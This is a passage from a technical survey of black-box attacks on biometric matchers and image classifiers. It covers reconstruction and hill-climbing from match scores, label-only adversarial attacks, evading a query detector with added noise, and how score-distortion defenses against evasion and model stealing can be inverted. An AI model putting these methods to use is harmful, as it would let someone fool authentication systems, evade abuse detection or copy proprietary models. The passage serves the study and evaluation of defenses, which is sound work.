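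Suppose an unknown point on a flat map is 5 units from a landmark at (0, 0), 8.06 from one at (10, 0) and 6.71 from one at (0, 10). These distances put the point at (3, 4). Rounding them to 5, 8 and 7 moves the estimate to (3.05, 3.8), which is still close. The landmarks are far apart, so rounding changes each distance by only a small fraction of its size.

In *Face Template Reconstruction from Match Scores*, Mohanty, Sarkar and Kasturi applied this idea to faces. They first used the matcher to compare up to 600 photographs of 150 people with one another. From these scores, they built a mathematical space in which the distance between two faces approximated the matcher's score for them. They then compared the photographs with an unknown target, used the scores to locate the target in that space, and converted its position back into an image. The attacker can choose all the photographs in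 advance because the choice doesn't depend on the target's scores.

The tests of the attack covered three matchers, one of them commercial, all set to a false accept rate of 1%. At that setting, the matchers correctly accepted 99% of genuine attempts in nearly every case. When the attack used 600 photographs, the commercial matcher accepted the reconstructed images for 94% of accounts in one set of 100 targets and 82% in another.

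For the rounding test, they compared 450 photographs with each target on the commercial matcher. With scores of two, three or four significant digits, the attack broke into 88% to 90% of accounts. With one significant digit, the success rate fell to 24%. An attacker who submitted one stranger's photograph at this setting would succeed about 1% of the time, so the reconstruction still captured something about the target. But the matcher would probably have accepted at least one of the 450 photographs, so the attacker would not have needed a reconstruction just to get in.

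Mohanty and colleagues found, as Adler did, that moderate rounding made very little difference but very coarse rounding made a large one. Their step sizes can't be compared because one is a fixed distance on a product's own scale and the other is a number of digits.

### Coarse scores from fingerprints and locked secrets

Some biometric systems return coarse scores for reasons unrelated to defense. Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues (2006), in *Hill-Climbing and Brute-Force Attacks on Biometric Systems*, attacked a prototype smart card that stored its owner's fingerprint template and did the matching itself. The card returned whole-number scores from 0 to 100 and accepted a fingerprint that scored 55 or higher.

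The hill-climbing attack started with 100 random patterns of minutiae, the points where a fingerprint's ridges end or split, and then altered the pattern that scored highest. Guessing with real fingerprints would have taken about 640 attempts on average. The attack broke 123 of the 150 accounts in fewer attempts than that, and 146 when it ran longer.

Adding or replacing a minutia often raised the score, while moving one slightly or turning it seldom did. When the attack also used small movements and deletions, it beat guessing on only 52 accounts. The researchers put this down to the card's insensitivity to small movements, which could come from the rounding, the matching algorithm or both. The card was also a fairly weak matcher, rejecting its real owners 17% of the time at this threshold, so a better one might have been harder to attack this way.

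A system can leak a coarse match score even if it doesn't return one. Biometric encryption binds a secret, such as a key, to a face or fingerprint so that only the right person can release it. In one scheme, the template links each bit of the secret to five positions. The right face makes all five agree, while an unrelated face produces a mixture. An attacker with the template and the software can count the positions that agree and use the total as a match score.

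Adler (2005), in *Vulnerabilities in Biometric Encryption Systems*, tested this on a simplified version of the scheme with a 20-bit secret. By his formula, the score could take only 41 values, from 0.20 to 1.00. He needed the method with added noise to raise the score. The attack reached a perfect 1.00, whereas real photographs of the enrolled person typically scored 0.82 to 0.86. Adler had adapted a fingerprint scheme to faces, and the company that developed the scheme said it had since improved it significantly, so the test does not show that the company's product was vulnerable.

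### Uneven steps

The effect of a step also depends on which scale the operator rounds. Innovatrics, which sells fingerprint-matching software, documents whole-number scores from 0 to 1,000 that are approximately −10 × log₁₀ of the false accept rate. A score of 20 corresponds to a rate of 1%, and a score of 40 to 0.01%. Each extra point cuts the rate by about a fifth, so the same step in the score changes the rate by a smaller absolute amount at higher scores.

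BioAPI's main result was the false accept rate itself, and rounding that rate in equal steps would give attackers with poor matches more detail than honest users with good ones. If an operator rounds the rate to the nearest 0.1 percentage points, every match above about 33 on the Innovatrics scale is reported as 0.0%, so honest users can't distinguish a good match from an excellent one. But an attacker whose poor image has a rate of around 20% sees a new value whenever the score improves by about 0.02 points, which is 50 times finer than a whole-number score.

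An operator could instead use wide steps below the decision threshold and narrow ones above it. Legitimate applications would still get detailed scores for accepted matches, but an attacker would see little detail until they found an image that the system accepts. They could still find one by guessing, and Adler's method could still exploit any step edges that remained below the threshold.

### What the standards have done since

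BioAPI later became an international standard, whose second edition is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric application programming interface* (2018). Version 2 of the specification, published in BSI's *Information technology biometric application programming interface*, excludes security requirements for biometric applications and matching services from its scope. A product can therefore conform to the interface without meeting any requirement about how much information its scores reveal.

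The interface's developers have also had reason to want more informative scores, because some systems combine several scores, for instance from a face and a fingerprint, before making a decision. ISO/IEC (2010) added support for combining scores in an amendment, and noted that scores expressed as false accept rates are generally unsuitable for this. A system that combines scores can still keep the detailed scores internal.

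Guidance from Common Criteria (2010), an international scheme for certifying product security, includes two hill-climbing attacks as worked examples. One changes the matcher's input data, and the other changes the image before the system extracts its features. The current standard on evaluating the security of biometric systems, ISO/IEC (2025), lists leakage of biometric data among the vulnerabilities to assess, and ISO/IEC (2022) covers threats to biometric systems and countermeasures.

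Evaluating each product makes more sense than fixing one step size for all of them. Adler's results came from commercial matchers of the early 2000s, and Huber notes that current systems commonly use templates extracted by deep neural networks. Their scores may not add up neatly from separate parts of the face, which could make Adler's noise less useful, but an attacker might find another way to keep the score near the edge of a step. An operator who wants to rely on rounding would have to attack their own matcher at the planned step size.

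## Queries needed to fool image classifiers with probabilities and with labels only

As with Adler's face images, the input to a general image classifier has too many pixels for an attacker to test one at a time. Inception-v3, a Google network that many studies attack, takes 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. The usual version returns probabilities for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

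The attacker wants to change the label without changing the image noticeably. Many studies let each colour value change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 13 of the usual 255 steps. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "dog". With 1,000 classes, the label changes when another class's probability overtakes that of the original class, so there is no single decision threshold.

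For a logistic model with d input features, d + 1 exact probabilities are enough to calculate every weight. A deep network's decision boundary is curved, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others, and a slope measured at one image becomes inaccurate as the image changes. The attacker has to measure the slope repeatedly, which is practical only if each measurement takes few queries.

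### A rough gradient from random directions

Two-sided finite differences, which change one input at a time, would take 536,406 queries for a single gradient of Inception-v3. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the numbers at once instead. They drew a random pattern u, added a small multiple of it to the image, subtracted the same multiple from the original, and queried both versions. The difference between the two scores gives the slope along u. Averaging over n patterns gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

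gradient ≈ (1/n) × Σ uᵢ × [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ

Here F is the score, x the image and σ the size of the change. Take an invented image with three pixels, whose true gradient is (0.4, −0.1, 0.2), and patterns that only raise or lower each pixel:

| Pattern | Slope along the pattern |
| --- | --- |
| +, +, + | 0.5 |
| +, +, − | 0.1 |
| +, −, + | 0.7 |
| +, −, − | 0.3 |

The attacker estimates the effect of the second pixel by adding the slopes where its sign is plus, subtracting the others and dividing by four: (0.5 + 0.1 − 0.7 − 0.3)/4 = −0.1. The effects of the other two pixels cancel out.

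This took eight queries, two more than changing the pixels separately. Random patterns save queries only when there are many dimensions and the attacker stops sampling long before the errors cancel out. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate, in 25 mirrored pairs. In 268,203 dimensions, 25 random directions capture on average only about √(25/268,203), or 1%, of the gradient's length. The estimate still points uphill on average, and the attacker takes hundreds of small steps, each moving every pixel value slightly up or down and undoing any change beyond the limit.

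An attack doesn't need an accurate gradient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time with the right signs for only the strongest 20% to 30% of the gradient's components.

### What the scores were worth in 2018

Ilyas and colleagues attacked the same Inception-v3 network with three kinds of output. All the attacks were targeted, with a randomly chosen class and a limit of 0.05. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but only 100 for the label-only attack. The last column applies a price they quote for one commercial service, $2.40 per 1,000 queries:

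| What the classifier returned | Success rate | Median queries | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2,700,000 | $6,480 |

When the classifier returns only the top class, the attacker can't start from the original photograph, because the target class doesn't appear in the output. Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph of the target class and gradually blended in the original. Between blending steps, they used the gradient estimate to raise the target's probability and keep it the top class.

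When the classifier returned only labels, the researchers used a substitute for the probability. They made 50 copies of the image, added small random noise to each, and counted how many the classifier still assigned to the target class. An image well inside the target's region keeps its label under noise more often than an image near the edge, so the count rises and falls roughly as the probability would. They then ran the previous attack on the counts. Each count takes 50 queries where a probability takes one, which accounts for nearly all of the about 54-fold increase in the median number of queries.

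An earlier version of the work, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), tested an attack that used only the probabilities of the top ten classes. The attack succeeded 95.5% of the time and took 104,342 queries on average. The two versions report different measures, and a few difficult images can pull an average far above the median, so this figure doesn't show that ten probabilities are less useful than one.

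### Labels near the boundary

Other label-only methods use bisection to find the boundary and then search near it. The attacker takes an image that the classifier labels differently from the original, such as another photograph or the original under heavy noise, and mixes the two in varying proportions to find where the label changes.

At a point on the decision boundary, small random changes to the image are informative because about half of them flip the label. The attacker adds up the changes that produce a wrong label and subtracts the ones that don't, which gives a direction pointing roughly straight across the boundary into the region of wrong labels. The attacker moves the image that way, bisects back towards the original to find a closer boundary point, and repeats. HopSkipJump, a method from 2020, works like this.

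An attacker with scores can use the same method but weight the patterns better. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each pattern by the difference between the probability of the most likely wrong class and that of the original class, so a pattern that moves the image far across the boundary counts for more than one that barely crosses it. With only labels, every pattern has a weight of plus or minus one.

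The better weights from exact scores give the attacker only a modest advantage. Suppose the patterns are Gaussian noise, the boundary is flat over the distance they cover, and there are far more dimensions than patterns. The attacker then needs π/2 times as many labels as exact scores, or about 57% more, to estimate a direction equally accurately. Label-only attacks also need extra queries to find the boundary and return to it after each step, and real boundaries curve. But this calculation gives no reason to think that label-only attacks must need hundreds of times as many queries as score-based attacks, as they did in 2018.

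### How the cost of labels fell

Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2018, takes a random walk along the boundary towards the original image, and most of its steps give the attacker very little information. OPT searches more systematically, using bisection to find the distance at which the label changes in any given direction from the original image. The attacker can then try to minimise this distance, even though the classifier returns only labels.

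Measuring each distance takes many queries. Sign-OPT checks only whether the distance is longer or shorter in a slightly different direction, which can be done with one query at the old distance. RayS simplifies the search further by moving every colour value up or down by the same amount, then reversing the signs in large blocks, followed by progressively smaller ones. It still measures the distance for each new pattern by bisection, which takes about ten queries.

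*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the attacker only needs to know which of two patterns is better. The attacker tries both at the same strength. If only one fools the classifier, that one is better. If both do, the attacker reduces the strength and tries again, and if neither does, the attacker increases it. At the median strength such patterns need to fool the classifier, each has an even chance of working. If the two outcomes are independent, a pair of queries identifies the better pattern half the time, so a comparison takes four queries on average. In the paper's experiments, ADBA-md, the version that aims for the median, took between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison.

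They compared the methods on 1,000 photographs per network, with a limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries for each photograph. All the attacks were untargeted. For Inception-v3 the results were:

| Method | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT | 18.1% | 2,214 | 1,419 |
| Sign-OPT | 35.0% | 2,253 | 1,337 |
| HopSkipJump | 21.9% | 734 | 358 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 672 | 339 |
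| ADBA | 99.4% | 461 | 156 |
| ADBA-md | 99.7% | 418 | 149 |

HopSkipJump's average query count is only slightly higher than that of RayS, but HopSkipJump failed on 78% of the photographs. The average must have excluded these failures, because counting them at 10,000 queries each would push it above 7,800. The test also suits some methods better than others. Most label-only attacks look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, as *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) notes, whereas RayS and ADBA try to keep the change to each colour value under a limit.

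Liu and colleagues reduced the number of queries again by choosing a better starting pattern. They generate it from the frequencies in the original photograph, which takes no queries, and then reverse blocks that follow the pattern's own shapes. On ResNet-50, another common ImageNet classifier, the attack succeeded on all 200 test photographs within 3,000 queries. It used a median of 39 label-only queries and an average of 180.

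### Scores and labels on the same network

Two papers allow a rough comparison between the two kinds of access. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, tested attacks with access to all the probabilities. They also targeted Inception-v3, with a limit of 0.05, at most 10,000 queries and 1,000 correctly classified photographs. One attack, Square Attack, adds coloured squares to the image at random and keeps those that make the original class less likely relative to the others. It succeeded 99.6% of the time with an average of 221 queries.

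ADBA-md's average of 418 labels is about 1.9 times that. The comparison is inexact because the two groups used different photographs, and Wang and colleagues shrank theirs to 224 × 224 pixels while Krone and colleagues used 299 × 299. Even so, the ratio is far below the 234-fold difference between full probabilities and labels in 2018.

On ResNet-50, a label-only attack has been reported to need fewer queries than one that uses scores. Liu and colleagues needed 180 labels, while *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists Square Attack with an average of 401 queries and a success rate of 99.8%. Receiving scores can't be a disadvantage, since an attacker can ignore them and run the label-only attack, so either the tests differ or Square Attack uses its scores poorly. The 2025 paper lists both a limit of 0.05 on each colour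 value and a limit of 5 on the overall change, so it's unclear which applies to the 401 queries.

Some recent papers still describe a much larger gap. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) states that strong attacks need dozens of queries with scores and thousands with labels. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) claims only that score-based attacks are generally stronger. This weaker claim seems right, but the best untargeted label-only attacks on undefended networks no longer need thousands of queries.

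Targeted attacks remain harder. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) explains that methods based on the local shape of the boundary waste many queries while the current image is still far from the original. *GuidedRay* (2026) starts from photographs of the target class. On ImageNet, it succeeded within 5,000 label-only queries 40% of the time with one photograph and 77% of the time with 30. Ilyas and colleagues had a higher success rate, but their median attack used 540 times as many queries.

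### Why counts from different papers rarely match

Query counts for the same attack can vary widely between tests. Wang and colleagues report that ADBA needed an average of 769 queries on ResNet-50, while Liu and colleagues report 249 with the same network and limit on each colour value. Liu and colleagues used 200 photographs instead of 1,000, and perhaps also a differently trained copy of ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues used the newest published weights, which may be harder to fool. Liu and colleagues also stopped at 5,000 queries instead of 10,000, but this can't explain the difference, because ADBA had succeeded on every photograph by then.

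Chance also affects the results when a test uses only 200 photographs. In Liu and colleagues' results, HopSkipJump's success rate falls from 23% with 3,000 queries to 21% with 5,000. Extra queries can't make an attack worse, so the drop must be due to random variation between runs.

The limit on how much an attack may change an image can matter more than whether the classifier returns probabilities or only labels. Reza and colleagues limit the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 19.4, but their limits for untargeted attacks were 1, 2 and 4. With full probabilities and 5,000 queries, their attack on ResNet-50 succeeded 61%, 85% and 98% of the time at these limits. Liu and colleagues did better with labels alone, under the looser limit on individual colour values.

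Success also depends heavily on whether the attack is targeted. With an L2 limit of 2 and 10,000 queries, Reza and colleagues' success rate was 94.6% for untargeted attacks and 23.4% for targeted ones.

Some papers don't report queries to success. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) compares label-only methods by the average L2 distance left after a fixed number of queries. This average doesn't show how many images had come under a given distance limit. Running every method in the same test would avoid most of these problems. Zheng, Yan and colleagues built *BlackboxBench* (2023), a shared codebase with 29 query-based attacks, for this purpose.

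Knowing how a network was trained may also help operators judge how easily it can be fooled. Liu and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers defended by adversarial training, which means they had learned from altered images as well as ordinary ones. The attack succeeded within 1,000 label-only queries about half the time, compared with 97.5% of the time on the ordinarily trained ResNet-50. The networks had different designs, so training may not explain the whole difference.

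### Limits on queries and detection of similar ones

A query count matters only relative to the number of queries an attacker can make. If an operator allowed only 50, Ilyas and colleagues' attack would end after a single gradient estimate, but Liu and colleagues' attack would still have fooled ResNet-50 on 55% of the photographs without using scores. Another version of Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 20.5% within five queries and 37% within ten. Its one important setting was set to the value that had given the best average results in these tests, so those two figures are probably slightly too high.

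The operator can also look for suspicious sequences of queries. Most of these attacks submit hundreds of nearly identical photographs, which ordinary users rarely do. Blacklight, a detector built on this observation, reduces each image to a set of short codes, called hashes, and raises an alarm when too many of them match those of earlier queries. With the threshold set at 25 matches, it caught every run of the older label-only attacks that Liu and colleagues tested, except for one version of an attack called Bounce, which it caught 95% of the time.

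Liu and colleagues then added random noise to their own queries. The images still looked similar to a person, but their hashes no longer matched, and Blacklight detected none of the runs. Liu and colleagues had designed the noise to defeat Blacklight's fingerprint, so the result is weak evidence about detectors that measure similarity in another way.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) aims to improve detection by using a more robust similarity measure and tracking how scores change over time. The operator can track these changes even while returning only labels. Withholding the scores may also give a detector more queries to examine, because label-only attacks usually need more. But if an attack needs a median of only 39 labels, the detector has to react quickly.

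### When flagged queries cost more

Benchmarks count every query equally. On a service that blocks prohibited images, however, a run of blocked uploads may get an account suspended, while nobody investigates an account whose uploads are all allowed. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore studied how attackers could minimise flagged queries instead of total queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes earlier research which found that all label-only attacks produce many flagged queries.

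Bisection shows why. Suppose the label changes at one of 1,000 positions between an allowed image and a blocked one. Bisection finds the place in ten queries, about half of which the service flags on average and all of which it may flag in the worst case. A more cautious attacker starts from the allowed side and moves forward in steps. The last column counts a flagged query as costing as much as 100 allowed ones:

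| Most flagged queries | Most queries in total | Highest possible cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 999 | 1,098 |
| 2 | 45 | 243 |
| 3 | 19 | 316 |
| 10 (bisection) | 10 | 1,000 |

If a single flagged query closes the account, the attacker has to move forward one position at a time, which takes 999 queries in total. Accepting a second flag cuts the total to 45, because the attacker can take large steps until the first flag and small ones after it. At this penalty per flagged query, two flags are the best compromise.

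Estimating the boundary's direction involves the same trade-off. At the boundary, where the service flags about half of the test images, the attacker gains at most 1 bit per label, or 2 bits per flagged query. If the attacker moves back until the service flags only 5% of the test images, the attacker gains at most 0.29 bits per label, but up to 5.7 bits per flagged query. Collecting the same information then takes about 3.5 times as many queries in total but only about a third as many flagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* modifies HopSkipJump to divide its queries between the two sides of the boundary according to the penalty for a query on each side.

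An attack that uses scores can need few queries and still be flagged on almost all of them. An untargeted attack such as Square Attack starts from the original image and stops at the first wrong label, so every query except the last returns the original label. If that label meant "blocked", an attack with 221 queries would produce 220 flags.

An attacker who starts from an allowed image can use scores to avoid flags, because the score rises before the decision changes. A deep network's score doesn't follow a simple formula like the one-dimensional spam filter's, so the attacker can't calculate the boundary from two scores. They would have to approach it in shorter steps, checking the prediction along the way. With labels alone, the attacker can't tell how close the boundary is until a query crosses it.

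## Noise and deliberate distortion in returned scores

An operator can also return a detailed score that is deliberately wrong. The aim is to keep the score roughly useful to honest customers while misleading an attacker who compares thousands of scores or trains a copy of the model on them. Some of these defenses are meant to stop evasion and others model extraction, and most look much weaker once the attacker knows how they work.

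### Random noise

The simplest method adds a fresh random number to every score. Suppose the one-dimensional spam filter, with k = 0.2 and a midpoint of 60, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker who estimates the slope at t = 65 from the scores at 64 and 66 has to measure a difference of 0.079, but the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.071. As with rounded scores, a wider step helps. Between 55 and 75 the difference is 0.684, which is much larger than the noise, but the estimated slope is about 0.034 instead of 0.039.

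Noise added to the output doesn't change the average score, so an attacker who repeats each query often enough can recover the original threshold and steepness. Noise added to the input does change the average. If the operator shifts t by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5, the averaged curve keeps its midpoint of 60, but its steepness appears to be about 0.17. An attacker who knows the size of the noise can correct for this.

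In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add Gaussian noise to each input. They show that the protection depends on the size of this noise relative to the attacker's changes to the input, including when the attacker adapts to the defense. The operator can't raise this ratio very far, because honest users get the same noise.

Input noise can also disturb label-only attacks, which output noise can't do if it leaves the label unchanged. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) explains that these attacks work close to the decision boundary, where a small shift is enough to change the label. The noise also changes the labels of honest inputs near the boundary. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended WideResNet-50 network classified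 correctly. Accuracy fell to 97.4% with the weaker of two noise levels and 95.8% with the stronger. When they ran Square Attack with 2,500 queries and changes to each colour value limited to 0.05, the network classified 1.6% of the attacked photographs correctly without noise, 46.4% with the weaker noise and 53.3% with the stronger.

Fu and colleagues also tried three modified attacks, which did little or no better against the noise. But all three changed only the rule for accepting a new image. None averaged the answers to repeated queries, which is the obvious thing to try when the noise changes with each query.

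Training a copy may itself average out some of the noise, since the errors in many training examples partly cancel. In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) added so much noise to the scores of a handwritten-digit classifier that the top label matched the original only 60% of the time. A copy trained on 19,200 of these answers still agreed with the original on 98% of test images. On pictures of clothing, however, similar noise reduced agreement to 9%, so the effect is hard to predict.

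The operator can stop an attacker from averaging out the noise by repeating a query if the noise is computed from the input itself, so that the same email always gets the same wrong score. The attacker can then query 100 values between t = 64.9 and t = 65.1, where the true score varies by less than 0.01, and average the returned scores. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a version of this called the smoothing attack, which averages a model's predictions over several altered copies of each input. Averaging works only if neighbouring inputs get different errors. If they get nearly the same error, the attacker has to work out the distortion and undo it.

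### Two distortions that keep the top label

Lee and colleagues proposed a distortion of this kind, called the reverse sigmoid. For two classes, the returned score is

p′ = p − β × (s(γ × logit(p)) − 0.5)

where s is the logistic function, β sets the strength of the distortion and γ its shape. With more classes, the service applies the formula to each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

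Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (AAA), designed theirs against evasion. Attacks such as Square Attack follow the margin, which is the difference between the logits of the two most likely classes. AAA cuts the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ and, in its linear version, reverses the order inside each one:

returned margin = 2c − true margin

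where c is the middle of the interval. The default τ is 6, so a true margin of 1 becomes 5 and a true margin of 5 becomes 1. In a two-class filter, the margin is just the size of the logit.

The next table applies both formulas to the spam filter, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2 for the reverse sigmoid. The filter still uses the true score to decide what to block:

| t | True score | Decision | Reverse sigmoid | AAA, linear |
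| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | 0.731 | allow | 0.691 | 0.993 |
| 70 | 0.881 | block | 0.802 | 0.982 |
| 75 | 0.953 | block | 0.836 | 0.953 |
| 80 | 0.982 | block | 0.830 | 0.881 |
| 85 | 0.993 | block | 0.808 | 0.731 |

With the reverse sigmoid, the attacker's original two queries, at t = 50 and t = 65, return 0.198 and 0.691. These scores give a steepness of 0.147 and put the boundary near t = 69 instead of 66.93. A third query at t = 80 reveals the distortion, because the fitted curve predicts 0.95 but the service returns 0.83. The distortion also blurs the threshold. Blocking starts at a returned score of 0.745, but an email with t = 100, which is spam by any standard, gets 0.734.

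AAA makes the steepness look like −0.2 between t = 60 and t = 90, so the score falls as the email gets worse. Both methods keep the score on the correct side of 0.5, which preserves the top label but can cause errors for a customer who wants a different threshold. For example, a customer who blocks emails with a returned AAA score of 0.8 or higher would block the email at t = 65 but allow the worse version at t = 85.

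Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by also steering the top probability towards a calibrated value, which matches how often the classifier is right. With many classes, it is possible to do both to some extent. If the top probability is 0.9 and nine other classes share the rest, the margin can range from 2.2 to 4.4, depending on how evenly they share it. With two classes, the probability determines the margin, so the two aims conflict.

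### Ignoring the misleading scores

Lee and colleagues tested the reverse sigmoid on five image datasets and one dataset of film reviews. Copies trained on 19,200 distorted answers agreed with the original 24 to 46 percentage points less often than copies trained on true scores. The drop is this large partly because the researchers looked for settings that made the copy at least 20% worse.

The protected models were as accurate as before on five data sets, and their accuracy fell from 75% to 73% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The scores changed much more. On the handwritten digits, each returned probability differed from the original by 0.17 on average. The largest possible average difference for ten probabilities that add up to 1 is 0.2, so little of the original confidence can have survived.

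They then assumed that the attacker knew about the defense, and compared four attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Copy's agreement with the original |
| --- | --- |
| Build the same distortion into the copy | 10% |
| Train the copy with a different error measure | 18% |
| Train a network to undo the distortion | 22% |
| Ignore the scores and use the labels | 78% |

The network trained on 16,670 pairs of true and distorted answers failed to undo the distortion, partly because different true scores can produce the same returned score. In the spam filter, a returned score of 0.802 could come from a true score of 0.881 or 0.995. An attacker who can vary t would soon learn which, because the returned score rises with t in the first case and falls in the second. With many classes, each class has this ambiguity, and Lee and colleagues count up to 2^K combinations for K classes.

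An attacker using only the labels needed 19,200 queries to reach 78% agreement, compared with 4,800 for an attacker with true scores. Lee and colleagues consider this a success because they aimed to make the scores useless to the attacker. But an operator who returned only labels would force the attacker to make just as many queries, without giving customers misleading scores. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) likewise notes that the defense fails against extraction from labels.

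### Following the score in both directions

AAA did very well against attackers who didn't know about it. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8 out of 255 per colour value, Square Attack cut an undefended network's accuracy from 94.8% to 0.1% in 2,500 queries. With AAA, accuracy under attack was 80.6%, compared with 67.4% for adversarial training and 49.2% for random input noise. AAA did not lower accuracy on ordinary images, and it reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 3.5% to 2.5%, whereas random noise raised it to 6.3%. Some of AAA's improvement probably comes from its calibration step, which an operator could use without distorting anything else.

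Chen and colleagues also tried an attacker who does the opposite of what the scores suggest. After 100 queries, this attack reduced accuracy under the linear version from 81.4% to 57.3%. They therefore designed a second version, in which the returned margin follows a sine wave around the true one. The same attack reduced that version's accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.4%.

Fu and colleagues' attack tries to lower the returned margin until it has made no progress for 23 rounds, then tries to raise it, and keeps switching. On the ImageNet network RegNet-Y, accuracy under the linear version fell from 79.9% with the ordinary attack to 17.5% with the alternating one, and under the sine version from 61.7% to 41.5%.

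The linear version has a worse problem, because an attacker who knows τ can reverse it. The formula reverses the order of margins inside an interval, so applying it twice restores the original. The attacker can turn a returned margin of 5 back into 1 and then run the ordinary attack. The calibration step makes this inexact for a real network, but only the sine version hides the true margin in principle, since several true margins can give the same returned one.

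Fu and colleagues' own defense, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), tries to trap attackers who go in either direction. It also divides the true margins into intervals of length 6, but it calculates the returned margin using one of two lines. If the true margin is d above the bottom of its interval, the service adds either 1.8 + 0.7d or 1.8 − 0.3d to the bottom value. Narrow slices of the interval alternate between the two lines.

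Suppose the true margin falls from 2.00 to 1.90. The returned margin drops from 3.20 to 1.23, so the attacker accepts the change. If the true margin then falls to 1.85, the returned margin rises to 1.245, which looks worse, so the attacker rejects a change that would have helped. An attacker who seeks higher returned margins instead has the same problem on the other line.

The most successful of the four attacks tried on DLD sometimes accepts an image that looks worse, in order to escape such traps. It reduced the accuracy of the three test networks to 60.9%, 66.3% and 81.4% with DLD, and to 58.1%, 61.5% and 78.0% without it. The attack did only slightly better without the defense, so it was barely using the scores, and these results are weak evidence of what a better attack could do.

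An attacker can do better by inverting the formula. Within an interval, the first line produces only values above 1.8 and the second only values below it, so the attacker can tell from the returned margin which line was used. A returned margin of 3.20 gives a true margin of (3.20 − 1.8)/0.7 = 2.00, and 1.23 gives (1.8 − 1.23)/0.3 = 1.90. Anyone who knows the two settings and sees precise scores for the top two classes can recover the true margin from a single answer. Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell the two lines apart, but none of their attacks tried inverting the formula.

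They rejected a version that picks the line at random, because an attacker could repeat a query until both answers appeared. They put the average number of queries needed at five when the lines are equally likely, but it is three: one to see the first answer and an average of two more to see the other.

Neither AAA nor DLD is meant to stop label-only attacks. Chen and colleagues could treat these as a minor threat in 2022 because the attacks needed thousands of queries, but some now need a median of a few dozen on undefended image classifiers (see the previous section).

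### Scores chosen to spoil a copy's training

The reverse sigmoid treats every copy alike. Prediction poisoning, introduced by Orekondy and colleagues, instead chooses each answer for the harm it would do to a copy in training. According to *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019), the service returns a weighted average

y′ = (1 − α) × y + α × η

where y is the true list of probabilities and η is a list that pushes the copy's weights in a direction as different as possible from the one y would push them in. A larger α gives more protection and less accurate answers.

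Suppose an attacker's copy of the spam filter currently gives an email a score of 0.60, and the true score is 0.73. Training on the true score would correctly raise the copy's score. If the service uses η = 0 and α = 0.25, it returns 0.55, which keeps the same top label but lowers the copy's score. But the same answer would move a copy that currently gives the email 0.50 closer to the true score. The operator can't see the attacker's copy and has to calculate η with a stand-in network, so the returned scores don't follow a fixed curve from which to read a false threshold or steepness.

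The method can change labels as well as scores. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) tests it on a CIFAR-10 classifier and reports an accuracy of 91.56% both without a defense and with mild poisoning, and 89.45% with stronger poisoning. The paper's own extraction attack uses only labels, and it presents these tests as evidence that the attack gets past the defense. That would be expected at the mild setting, where the labels were as accurate as without the defense.

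*How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaces the original heuristic for choosing η with a provably optimal algorithm that deflects the copy's training further. Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu (2025) object in *DivQAT* that both methods delay every answer and that the newer one assumes the attacker sends queries in large batches.

### Working back to the true scores

An attacker who knows the distortion can also try to recover the true scores before training the copy. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes the best possible way to do this. The attacker runs the defense on many possible true scores, keeps those that would produce the returned scores, and averages them. The reverse sigmoid returns 0.802 for true scores of both 0.881 and 0.995, so if the two are equally common, the attacker's best guess is 0.94. If only one true score fits, as with DLD, the attacker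 recovers it exactly.

A full table of possible answers would be impossibly large, so Tang and colleagues search only near the true answer in their experiments. This makes the test demanding, since a real attacker wouldn't know where to look. They leave out random noise because an attacker with unlimited queries can average it out, leaving only a fixed distortion. Other attacks train a neural network to recover the true answer. *QUEEN* (2024), another extraction defense, names Tang and colleagues' attack and the one in *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) as the greatest threats to it, and tests against both.

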